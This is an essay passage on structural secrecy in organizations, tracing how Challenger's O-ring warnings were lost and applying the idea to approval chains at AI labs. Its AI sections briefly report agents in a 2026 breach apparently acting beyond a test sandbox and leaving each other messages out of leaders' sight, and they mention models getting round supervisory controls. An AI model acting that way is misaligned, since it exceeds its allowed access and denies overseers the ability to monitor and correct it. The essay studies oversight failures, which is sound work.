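# Structural secrecy and compartmentalized risk information in AI labs

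## What structural secrecy means

Structural secrecy is a term from the sociology of organizations for the way an organization's ordinary arrangements can keep people from learning of a danger, or from understanding it, without anyone intending to hide anything. For example, a technician tests a component, sees it behave in a way the design does not allow, and writes that down. The technician's team studies the fault, decides that the component can tolerate it, and files the report where the rules require. A manager who has to cover forty components in a short briefing gives this one a line. The director reads the briefing and signs the approval without having seen the technician's report.

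Something close to this happened in the 2000s at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust. Staff submitted more than 900 incident reports about understaffing and other safety concerns. Dixon-Woods and Martin write in *Organisational culture* that the trust neglected the reports while its senior leaders believed it met the standards for quality and service.

The term comes from Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who studied the decision by NASA, the US space agency, to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. Vaughan expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the presidential commission's report seemed to describe calculating managers who had acted recklessly. But in archives of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, she found that the actions the commission had taken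 for rule violations conformed to NASA's rules. She used structural secrecy to explain why, if managers had not hidden the fault in the shuttle's booster rockets, nobody outside the small group working on the boosters had stepped in during the years before the launch.

### The definition and its parts

Vaughan devotes a chapter of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to structural secrecy. In a passage that Dixon-Woods and Martin quote, she defines it as the way an organization's structure, its processes and transactions, the patterns in which information arrives, and its relations with regulators "systematically undermine the attempt to know and interpret situations". Interpreting matters here as much as knowing. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the faults that destroyed the shuttles Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, and knew the history of those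 faults, but the organization's structure obscured how serious they were.

Most parts of the definition appear in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998), an article that condenses the book. Division of labour comes first because it follows from size alone. As an organization grows, people in one part can no longer watch what people in another part do, and each unit knows its own tasks and goals. A person can even take part in a violation without knowing it, because each step may look legitimate to whoever performs it.

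Hierarchy adds physical and social distance within an organization. People at the top cannot easily learn what happens at the bottom, and people at the bottom often do not know what those at the top believe or expect.

Specialized language hides information even from people who have the document. Before a shuttle could fly, the team responsible for each component had to find it an "Acceptable Risk", and Vaughan observes that reaching this label routinely turned technical uncertainty into certainty. The engineers knew how much argument lay behind the label, but a reader two levels up would see a settled result. Even the presidential commission, which had months to investigate, misread how NASA managers had reached the decision because it did not understand the terms they used, Vaughan told Columbia Magazine.

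Reporting rules meant to spread information can end up restricting it. A rule that sends every document to everyone produces paper that nobody reads. An executive summary conveys the main points but omits the rest. A rule can also set the wrong threshold for reporting. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* recounts the commission's finding that NASA's procedure for tracking anomalies caught only those "outside the data base". Under that rule, a recurring fault stops attracting notice because it has happened before.

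Reviewers' attention is also limited. The commission found that NASA's list of critical items contained so many problems that each one seemed less serious. Reviewers facing that many problems rely on oral briefings, usually given by the people whose work they are reviewing. Changing technology makes this worse, because keeping up with it takes time away from a reviewer's main job.

Structural secrecy can also arise when regulators depend on the organization they regulate. NASA's internal safety offices got their money and authority from NASA itself, lost staff to cost-cutting, and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was more independent but inspected only at long intervals. According to Vaughan, both learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious.

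Vaughan calls these "conditions common to all organizations", so they cannot by themselves explain why one organization has a disaster and another does not. Her theory partly meets this objection because structural secrecy is only one of its three factors. The others are the beliefs that a working group builds up about its own technology, and a wider culture of schedules, budgets and rule-following that makes those beliefs look reasonable. In her theory, structural secrecy explains only why no outsider corrected the group. How much it contributed to a particular failure has to be settled by evidence from that case.

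### Concealment, silence and normalization of deviance

Deliberate concealment is the most familiar of three things that look like structural secrecy from outside. In the American heavy electrical equipment industry, executives colluded to fix prices and later admitted they had known it was illegal and harmful. Vaughan cites the case as early support for the view that managers break rules by calculation. This kind of secrecy ends when the people keeping the secret confess. In structural secrecy no one is deliberately keeping a secret, so an investigator who interviews everyone involved may find only people who passed on what their jobs required.

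Employees may also say nothing because they are afraid to. Dixon-Woods and Martin write that many staff at Mid Staffordshire felt unable to speak up about what they saw. Their silence left no record, whereas the 900 incident reports from the same trust existed but had no reader who would act on them. An organization can encourage people to speak and still have nobody whose job is to read what they write. The distinction is not perfectly clean, though, because Dixon-Woods and Martin trace part of the neglect to "comfort-seeking", in which leaders look for reassurance and avoid information that might disturb it, and they count this as a contributor to structural secrecy. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, distinguishes more sharply, listing the denial of risk and "structural impediment" as separate kinds of information failure.

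Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for gradually accepting a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the craft, which the design did not permit. From the first flight in 1981, NASA classed the damage as a maintenance problem, and days after the loss of Columbia the shuttle programme manager still said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." In such cases everybody sees the sign and misjudges it, which could happen even in a workshop of five people with no hierarchy. A large organization can also lose a warning while its author is still alarmed.

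In Vaughan's account the two processes reinforce each other. A team at first treats an anomaly as an increased risk. It then runs tests, makes calculations, repairs what it can, and concludes that the component can tolerate the fault. The team passes this conclusion and the supporting data up the hierarchy. People higher up have no tests of their own, so they can question only what the team presents, and a team that answers each challenge with figures tends to persuade them. Their approval makes the team's judgment the organization's official position, and the team measures the next anomaly against that position. The hierarchy thus makes the judgment harder to correct. The judgment also limits what gets reported, because an anomaly that engineers no longer regard as serious doesn't meet the criteria for a report.

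Engineers who worried about the rubber seals in Challenger's boosters left a trail of memos. Vaughan notes that there were no such memos about foam loss, and no worried engineers, in the years before Columbia's last flight. NASA had come to treat foam loss as normal so early that there were hardly any warnings to get lost in the hierarchy.

### Turner and scattered information

Before Vaughan, the British sociologist Barry Turner also looked for the origins of disasters in the movement of information. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined the public inquiries into three major disasters to learn under what conditions large-scale failures of intelligence develop. He found several common features, including rigid beliefs within institutions, distracting "decoy" problems and the neglect of complaints from outsiders.

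Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that a disaster has an incubation period, in which warnings accumulate but nobody recognizes them. Much of the relevant information exists during this period, but it is scattered among people and organizations who cannot assemble it. Turner called this a "variable disjunction of information", in which the parties dealing with a problem cannot all obtain the same facts and so hold different views of what the problem is. Closing this gap in information completely would take more time and effort than anyone has, so it persists even among competent people.

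Later writers on safety have often repeated this claim. Safeguard's *When concerns are blocked* holds that in major accidents, the knowledge needed for prevention existed somewhere in the system but was out of reach of the people with the power and inclination to use it. This view needs some care, because investigators work backwards from the accident and so know which fragments of information to collect. They seldom count the similar fragments in the same files that led to nothing, while the people who had to act beforehand faced all of them at once.

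Turner's and Vaughan's accounts also imply different remedies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on responsible AI, treats Challenger as the standard example of a failure to integrate knowledge of risks. That is closer to Turner's account, and it suggests that the remedy is to bring the pieces together. But NASA already held a formal review before each launch for this purpose, with engineering assessments sent out in advance and participants whose task was to find flaws in them. Vaughan concludes that the review worked well but structural secrecy remained, because the reviewers relied on the team under review for both the facts and their interpretation. Bringing information together helps only if at least one reviewer can interpret it independently.

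### Honest staff and full compliance

By definition, structural secrecy can persist when staff are honest and follow every procedure. Compliance can even strengthen it. Vaughan argues that following the rules assured NASA's engineers that their risk assessments were correct.

Punishing individuals therefore leaves the cause in place. An organization may dismiss or transfer the manager who signed, but the next person in the post will receive the same summaries from the same teams. Vaughan holds that people must answer for the harm they do, but she objects to relying on punishment as a deterrent, because it does not deter people who see nothing wrong in what they are doing. She cites a study of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two.

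NASA's history is a rough test of whether an organizational problem persists when the people change. After Challenger, Vaughan reports, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, yet the pattern returned seventeen years later with Columbia. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that the last paragraph of her book had predicted another accident because the social causes of the first remained. The recurrence is good evidence that replacing people was not enough. It is weaker evidence that changing the structure would have been, since NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had asked for. The official report on Columbia found the same organizational causes, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because Vaughan joined the investigating board's staff and largely wrote the chapter on those causes.

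The strongest challenge to this reading of Challenger is that, the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters recommended against launching, and their own managers reversed the recommendation. Those managers had heard the warning, so structural secrecy cannot excuse them. At most it explains why NASA staff on the call did not know that the engineers still objected.

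### Deliberate secrecy and AI labs

Some organizations also limit the flow of information on purpose. Under a need-to-know rule, people get only the information their own task requires. Compartmentalization divides secret work into units whose members may not share information with other units. Costas and Grey, in *Secrecy at Work*, regard secrecy as part of every workplace, and protecting knowledge from competitors as an obvious use of it. *Hyperloop transportation technologies*, a study of a company developing high-speed transport, reports that the company's leaders compartmentalized information partly for fear of theft and partly to stop part-time contributors from spending their hours on background information. Such rules are deliberate, but when they also keep a colleague from learning of a danger, that effect is structural secrecy, because nobody set out to hide the danger.

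Structural secrecy matters in AI laboratories because the people who authorize a model's training, internal use or release rely on specialist teams for much of what they know about its dangers. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that safety teams, product teams and leadership at the leading labs work with different incentives and different information, and that a lab could complete every safety process and still end in catastrophe. Their evidence for structural secrecy is thin, because it relies on the public departures of safety researchers who said that their employers put products first, and executives may well have heard such researchers and overruled them. *The New York Times* described such a case in September 2026, in a report reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.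 Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, find that theories of organizational failure closely match incidents at AI developers between May and September 2026, but they present the match as plausible and do not claim to have tested causes. Structural secrecy explains a failure when a warning never reached the people in charge, or reached them without its seriousness. If they received the full warning and overruled it, better reporting would have changed nothing, and the remedy has to address who has the power to stop the work.

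## Who must learn of a warning before an AI lab trains, uses or releases a model

Which people in charge must learn of a warning at an AI lab depends on what the lab is about to do with its model. A public release usually involves an advisory group, an executive who decides, and a board committee that oversees the decision. Decisions to continue a training run or let the lab's own staff use the model have often involved far fewer people.

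### The path of a report at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no internet access. The engineer finds that the model has downloaded a file from a public website and writes a short anomaly report with the log attached. The report can be escalated by two routes, one for incidents and one for decisions about the model.

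OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, outlines how it handles possible safety incidents. Staff judge whether an event is a safety incident, decide how severe it is, and notify the "appropriate internal teams". A response team then looks for the cause and contains the damage. OpenAI also checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities, but it names no executive or director who must be told of the event.

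Since August 2026, some of these reports have come from automated systems instead of engineers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The first people to receive the warning can therefore stop the work themselves, without passing it through most of the hierarchy. This helps only with behaviour that the detectors recognize.

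OpenAI's decision process follows its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The first version, published in December 2023, assigned a Preparedness team to run evaluations and summarize the latest evidence in regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

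Under the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a capabilities report presents the evidence on whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and a safeguards report presents the evidence on whether the protections are good enough. The advisory group consists of senior staff from several departments. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it judges those protections and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the group can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

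The last group that must learn of a warning is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI wrote that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The committee can ask for information, but it needs to know about a concern before it can ask for the details.

The engineer's log stops near the start of this path. Colleagues on the incident team may read it, but the advisory group reads reports about the whole model, and the chief executive reads those reports and the group's advice. OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, but only "if applicable". The advisory group will therefore learn of the download only if somebody lower down has already classed it as serious. NASA's safety bodies depended on the shuttle's engineers in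 the same way.

One OpenAI requirement could work against this. When the company accepts a risk, it has to write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. Anyone with an anomaly report could compare it with those conditions, but only if they have read the justification. If the justification depends on the model being unable to leave its sandbox, for example, a single downloaded file is important, however trivial it looked to the person who found it.

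### Training runs and internal use

The release process covers only the end of a model's development. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical for models that could open new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, but only a Critical model needs them during development "irrespective of deployment plans". Below the Critical level, the framework never requires the advisory group to approve the next stage of training.

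The rules cover only some internal use of models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that the company uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets round the controls meant to supervise it. An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to models that pursue unintended aims during internal use, but objected that OpenAI had committed itself to little because it had not stated how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

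The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in this less regulated area. The agents involved were taking part in a test, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype it never intended to release. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. So for some of this work, nobody had to approve the next step and there was no monitoring for anomalies.

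*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposes that the company require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of going ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make its own as rigorous.

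Bu Shuqing of the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn describes the procedure in more detail. The safety case has to cover the model's training for good behaviour, the sandbox and the monitoring. A second staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee also get access to the case. If somebody finds a new flaw that might invalidate it, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

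The dissent report gives the reviewers a second interpretation of the evidence, which NASA's launch reviewers lacked. How independent the report is will depend on who its author works for and whether the author can see the raw logs or only the training team's account of them. In September, OpenAI was still introducing these rules and expected to revise them.

The table shows how much the approval steps at OpenAI vary from stage to stage.

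| Stage | What the decision-maker reads | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run before September 2026 | No required document below the Critical level | No required adviser | No named approver |
| Frontier reinforcement learning run under the September 2026 guidelines | Safety case, dissent report and the team's answer | Author of the dissent report | Senior research and safety leaders, each with a veto |
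| Internal use | Risk justification, in some cases | Safety Advisory Group, where the framework applies | Leadership, where the framework applies |
| Public release | Capabilities report and safeguards report | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or appointee; the board committee can delay |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division is sensible because the main task during research is to contain the model, while after release the company also has to prevent customers from misusing it.

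### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other leading labs have similar chains but differ in what reaches the top. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the companies' published policies, notes that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, staff wrote a capability report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to respond. If they chose to proceed, they had to give the board and the trust their decision, the report and others' comments on it. From the comments, a director could see whether anyone had disagreed, which a recommendation alone would not show. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around periodic reports on the overall risk from its models.

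Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with "alert thresholds", which are evaluation results suggesting that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan for approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The policy lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an evaluator who reads it cannot tell which council has to learn of a given result. Because the process is triggered by a test result, news of an event that no test was designed to measure, such as the downloaded file, would have to reach the councils some other way.

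*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all three companies had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their protections proved insufficient. It also found that the companies had only stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. A halting condition works only if someone with the power to halt knows it has been met, so these policies were weakest on oversight, the part that matters most for structural secrecy.

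### When the overseers did not know

Two episodes at OpenAI, both from before it had a published framework, show what can happen when executives are not required to inform the people above them. The first is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board received no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Toner is a party to the dispute, as one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, a decision the company reversed within days.

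Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dispute, replied that a law firm's review had found that product safety concerns had not been the reason for the dismissal. In The Economist, Taylor and a fellow director, Larry Summers, added that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They argued that the launch had not been a major decision, but did not claim that anyone had told the directors about it.

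Their argument has some merit, since hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But the executives misjudged the launch's importance, which shows the risk of letting them decide what is worth mentioning. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns internally about the company's security practices before the launch. Directors who do not know that a product is coming have no occasion to ask about such concerns.

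The second episode took place in India. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve uses of powerful models before they reached the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After looking further, it confirmed that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later.

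OpenAI's directors seem to have found out by chance. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that an OpenAI employee told a director about the test just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman had told directors the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one, a discrepancy that another summary from Altman would not have revealed.

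Neither episode is a clear case of structural secrecy. If Altman withheld the information on purpose, as Toner's account implies, that was concealment. Microsoft's mistaken denial is closer to structural secrecy, since a large company can easily fail to tell its spokespeople what a product team did two years earlier, but an outsider cannot rule out a less innocent explanation.

OpenAI later adopted its framework, in December 2023, and announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman sat on the committee until that September, when it became an independent body of the board. A major release that bypassed the committee today would break a published procedure. A small trial by a partner company, like the one in India, might still fall outside the committee's oversight, which OpenAI described as covering "major model releases".

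### The case that labs show structural secrecy

Barkett and colleagues make the broader claim that structural secrecy already operates inside the leading labs, together with production pressure, false reassurance from past success and the weakening of independent oversight. Their reasoning from the division of labour is sound, since information about an anomaly can be lost at several points in OpenAI's approval path. But they need to show that warnings have been lost, and most of their evidence does not address this.

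People who argue that AI labs have structural secrecy rely first on the public departures of safety researchers. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time. Leaders could not have had a long disagreement with him if his concerns had never reached them. His resignation is good evidence of a conflict over priorities but almost no evidence of how information moved.

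Their second piece of evidence is that labs may document the findings of red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without giving those findings any power to change a decision. This describes a lack of authority, which can exist even when the chief executive has seen the findings. The works they cite for it are also technical papers on red-teaming methods, which do not examine how companies make decisions.

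The historical cases that Barkett and colleagues discuss raise the same difficulty. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, fits structural secrecy fairly well. Operators had dealt with small faults informally for years, so knowledge of them never reached anyone who could have acted on it. But in their recommendations, Barkett and colleagues conclude that in all three disasters they discuss, people had raised concerns through the proper channels and "were overruled through appropriate processes". They therefore recommend that managers answer safety objections in writing and that objections go up outside the chain of command. These measures suit overruled warnings at least as well as lost ones.

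They write that the conditions they identify are consistent with labs drifting toward failure, but that the departures are equally consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. To tell drift from learning, they propose coding successive versions of the labs' safety policies to see whether changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. That study would help show whether standards are slipping, but not who received a warning. They also propose placing former staff's accounts on a common timeline, which could show who received a warning if the accounts included names and dates.

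The best evidence for their claim is an event they mention only in connection with false reassurance. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages on a message board, yet OpenAI reports that in early July its leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. This one case shows that structural secrecy occurs within a leading lab, but not how common it is.

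### How to tell a lost warning from an overruled one

For any particular decision, an investigator can tell the two apart by establishing who knew what, and when. The investigator first identifies when the decision was made and who could have stopped it, then collects the warnings that existed before that moment, leaving out everything people learned afterwards. For each warning and each decision-maker, the investigator looks for proof of receipt, such as an email, meeting minutes or, best of all, a reply. Finally, the investigator compares what the decision-maker received with what the author of the warning had written.

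If there is no sign that the decision-maker received a warning, it was probably lost. If they received a version without the author's alarm, that also counts as structural secrecy, because the warning's meaning was lost. If they received the full warning, answered it and went ahead, they overruled it. The hard case is a warning that was received but not answered, because an executive may have chosen to ignore the email or may never have read it among several hundred others.

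The emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives before the breach pass this test for an overruled warning. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which is based on messages its reporters saw, reports that the executives answered by citing the release schedule. Because they gave a reason for refusing, they must have understood the request. According to the employees, quoted by Marcus, the company added no security measures.

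The result applies only to the people who received the emails. Yang Liang of the Chinese news site DoNews, summarizing the same report, writes that OpenAI staff said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. By overruling a warning, one executive can keep it from everyone higher up. The investigator therefore has to repeat the test at each level, including the board committee, and may find that the same warning was overruled at one level and lost at the next.

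The two employees complained that monitoring was inadequate in general. The sighting of agents exchanging messages was a separate warning about a specific fact, of the kind that better monitoring should reveal. OpenAI executives rejected the general complaint, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn of the sighting in time. Treating the two as one warning leads to the wrong conclusion that the leaders knew either everything or nothing.

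A decision-maker can also defeat the test by arranging not to know, for example by asking staff not to write a concern down or by cancelling the briefing where it would have come up. The record would then look as if the warning had been lost. So when the record doesn't show that a decision-maker received a warning, an investigator should also ask whether they turned down a chance to hear it. Memories are weak evidence of this, because after an accident executives have reason to remember being told less, and the people who gave the warnings have reason to remember being clearer.

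Outsiders have had to rely largely on recollections like these to learn about the episodes of 2022. If OpenAI follows its September 2026 guidelines, each frontier reinforcement learning run will produce a safety case, a dissent report and the training team's answer. If OpenAI dates and keeps these documents, investigators will be able to see which warnings the reviewers had when they let a run go ahead.

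## How warnings weaken on the way up a hierarchy

The person who can stop the work rarely sees an engineer's warning in its original wording. At each level between them, someone decides what matters and writes a shorter version.

### Why doubt disappears in a summary

Summaries are unavoidable because nobody has time to read everything. Suppose every manager supervises seven people, and each person at the bottom of the organization writes reports that take an hour to read each week. A first-level manager has seven hours of reading a week. Reading everything would take a manager one level higher 49 hours a week, and a manager above that 343.

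In *Organizations* (1958), the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when a person draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences without the evidence. Recipients can do little to check the inferences, so they mostly have to decide how far to trust the person who made them.

For example, an engineer writes that a seal held in nine tests out of ten and that nobody knows why it leaked in the tenth. The team leader reports that the seal performs adequately, apart from one unexplained leak. The head of department tells the director that the seal presents no major problem. Each statement is a fair summary of the one before it, but the director does not know about the leak.

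Self-interest makes this worse. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that officials who depend on their superiors for promotion tend to pass welcome news upward and soften unwelcome news. In a 1967 article on firm size, the economist Oliver Williamson applied similar reasoning to instructions travelling down the hierarchy. If each level carries out only part of what its superiors intend, the losses compound and eventually limit how large a firm can profitably grow.

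### The arithmetic of filtering

If each of six levels passes on half of the information it receives, 1/64 of the original information, or about 1.6%, reaches the top.

If a warning has to pass four managers, and each has an 80% chance of forwarding it, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The warning is more likely to be lost than to arrive, even though most people would call a manager who forwards four out of five warnings reliable.

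A second route to the top, independent of the first and equally reliable, raises the chance that a warning arrives from 41% to 65%, because both routes fail 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59). A single route would match that only if each of its four managers forwarded about 90% of warnings.

The two routes have to be independent, however. If both start with the same team leader, the warning arrives 61% of the time. If they share the first three managers and separate only at the last step, it arrives 49% of the time. An engineer therefore gains most from a second route that does not begin with their own manager.

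This model leaves out how discarding reports can help. Suppose one report in a hundred is serious, and each manager forwards 80% of the serious reports but only 30% of the trivial ones. After four levels, about one in three of the reports that reach the top is serious, but 59% of the serious reports never get there.

The model also wrongly assumes that warnings are lost at random. A manager who discards a report because the rules class that kind of fault as minor will discard later reports of it too, so repeating the warning achieves nothing. A second reporting route doesn't help either if it applies the same rule. Finally, the model counts a warning as delivered even if it no longer conveys urgency when it arrives. All these problems affected the reports on the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets.

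### The seals and the levels of review

Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, and putty in front of them served as a heat shield. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found that neither organization had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

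A 1977 test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. In 1978 and 1979 John Miller, who headed Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, signed two memos objecting to the design, and the second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo.

NASA first listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that a backup existed. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and removed the R. Several managers still believed, with some reason, that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, but the official list did not include this qualification.

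Before each flight, the evidence on the boosters went up through four levels of management. Thiokol, at Level IV, certified in writing that its hardware was ready. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, reviewed the certificate at Level III, and further boards at Marshall then reviewed it. In January 1986, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I. Moore chaired the final Flight Readiness Review about two weeks before launch.

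### What the reviews heard about the O-rings

Hot gas first burned into an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, eroding it by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the readiness reviews for the third flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. On that basis, Marshall began to describe erosion as "acceptable".

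The margin between these two figures was about 5%. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined the model engineers used to predict erosion. They had fitted a curve to scattered data, some of which lay at twice the predicted value and some at half. A manager who saw only the result could not tell that the uncertainty was many times larger than the margin.

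The coldest shuttle launch before Challenger's final flight was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at an estimated 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments and blackened the grease behind it. An appendix to the commission's report traces this damage through the reviews for the next mission and reproduces the presenters' charts.

| Date in 1985 | Review | Charts reproduced | What the reviewers heard |
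|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Booster project, Marshall | 26 | A detailed history of the damage; low temperature had made it more likely |
| 12 February | Shuttle projects office, Marshall | 18 | A slightly shorter version; low temperature still among the conclusions; an "acceptable risk" |
| 14 February | Centre board, Marshall | 1 | No detailed account |
| 21 February | Level I, headquarters | 2 | Acceptable because of limited exposure and "redundancy"; no mention of temperature |

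Reviewers at headquarters learned that the rings had been damaged, but not that cold might have caused the damage. They also heard that the joint had a backup, although Marshall had stopped officially classifying it that way more than two years earlier.

Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after compression. At 100°F (38°C) a ring kept contact with the metal throughout. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August 1985. Aldrich and Moore never heard about Thiokol's concern about cold.

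In late 1985 a warning weakened in the same way within ten days. A November flight had eroded both nozzle joints, where the exhaust nozzle meets the booster, and gas had passed the first O-ring in one of them. On 2 December the booster project board discussed the damage. On 4 December Mulloy told the next board that the O-rings' performance was "within experience base". On 11 December participants in the Level I review heard that the flight had no anomalies.

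"Anomaly" had become a technical term. Aldrich told the commission that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and so had not logged it in the system that would have reported it to his office for each flight.

### The launch constraint

The worst O-ring damage before the Challenger accident came to light in June 1985, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches. Gas had also eroded the second ring, which had never happened before. Mulloy responded by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle.

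Several commissioners understood "launch constraint" to mean that NASA should not fly until it had fixed the problem. Mulloy explained that it required him to show, at each readiness review, that any new damage lay within previous experience. He waived the constraint before each of the next six flights. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Headquarters did hear about the damage itself. On 2 July 1985 Mulloy told the Level I review that Marshall had closed the problem by testing the nozzle joints for leaks at a higher pressure. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. The commission found nozzle O-ring damage on 88% of flights after the change, compared with 12% when Marshall tested at the lowest pressure.

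The constraint disappeared from view at the end of the year. Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still working on it. When the chairman asked the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall staff entered the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the constraint was missing from the readiness review. His explanation only partly fits the dates, because the Level I review took place on 15 January, when Marshall had recorded the request but not the closure.

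The commission found no mention of the O-ring problems anywhere in the readiness papers for Challenger's flight, which formed a stack several inches thick.

### The night of 27 January 1986

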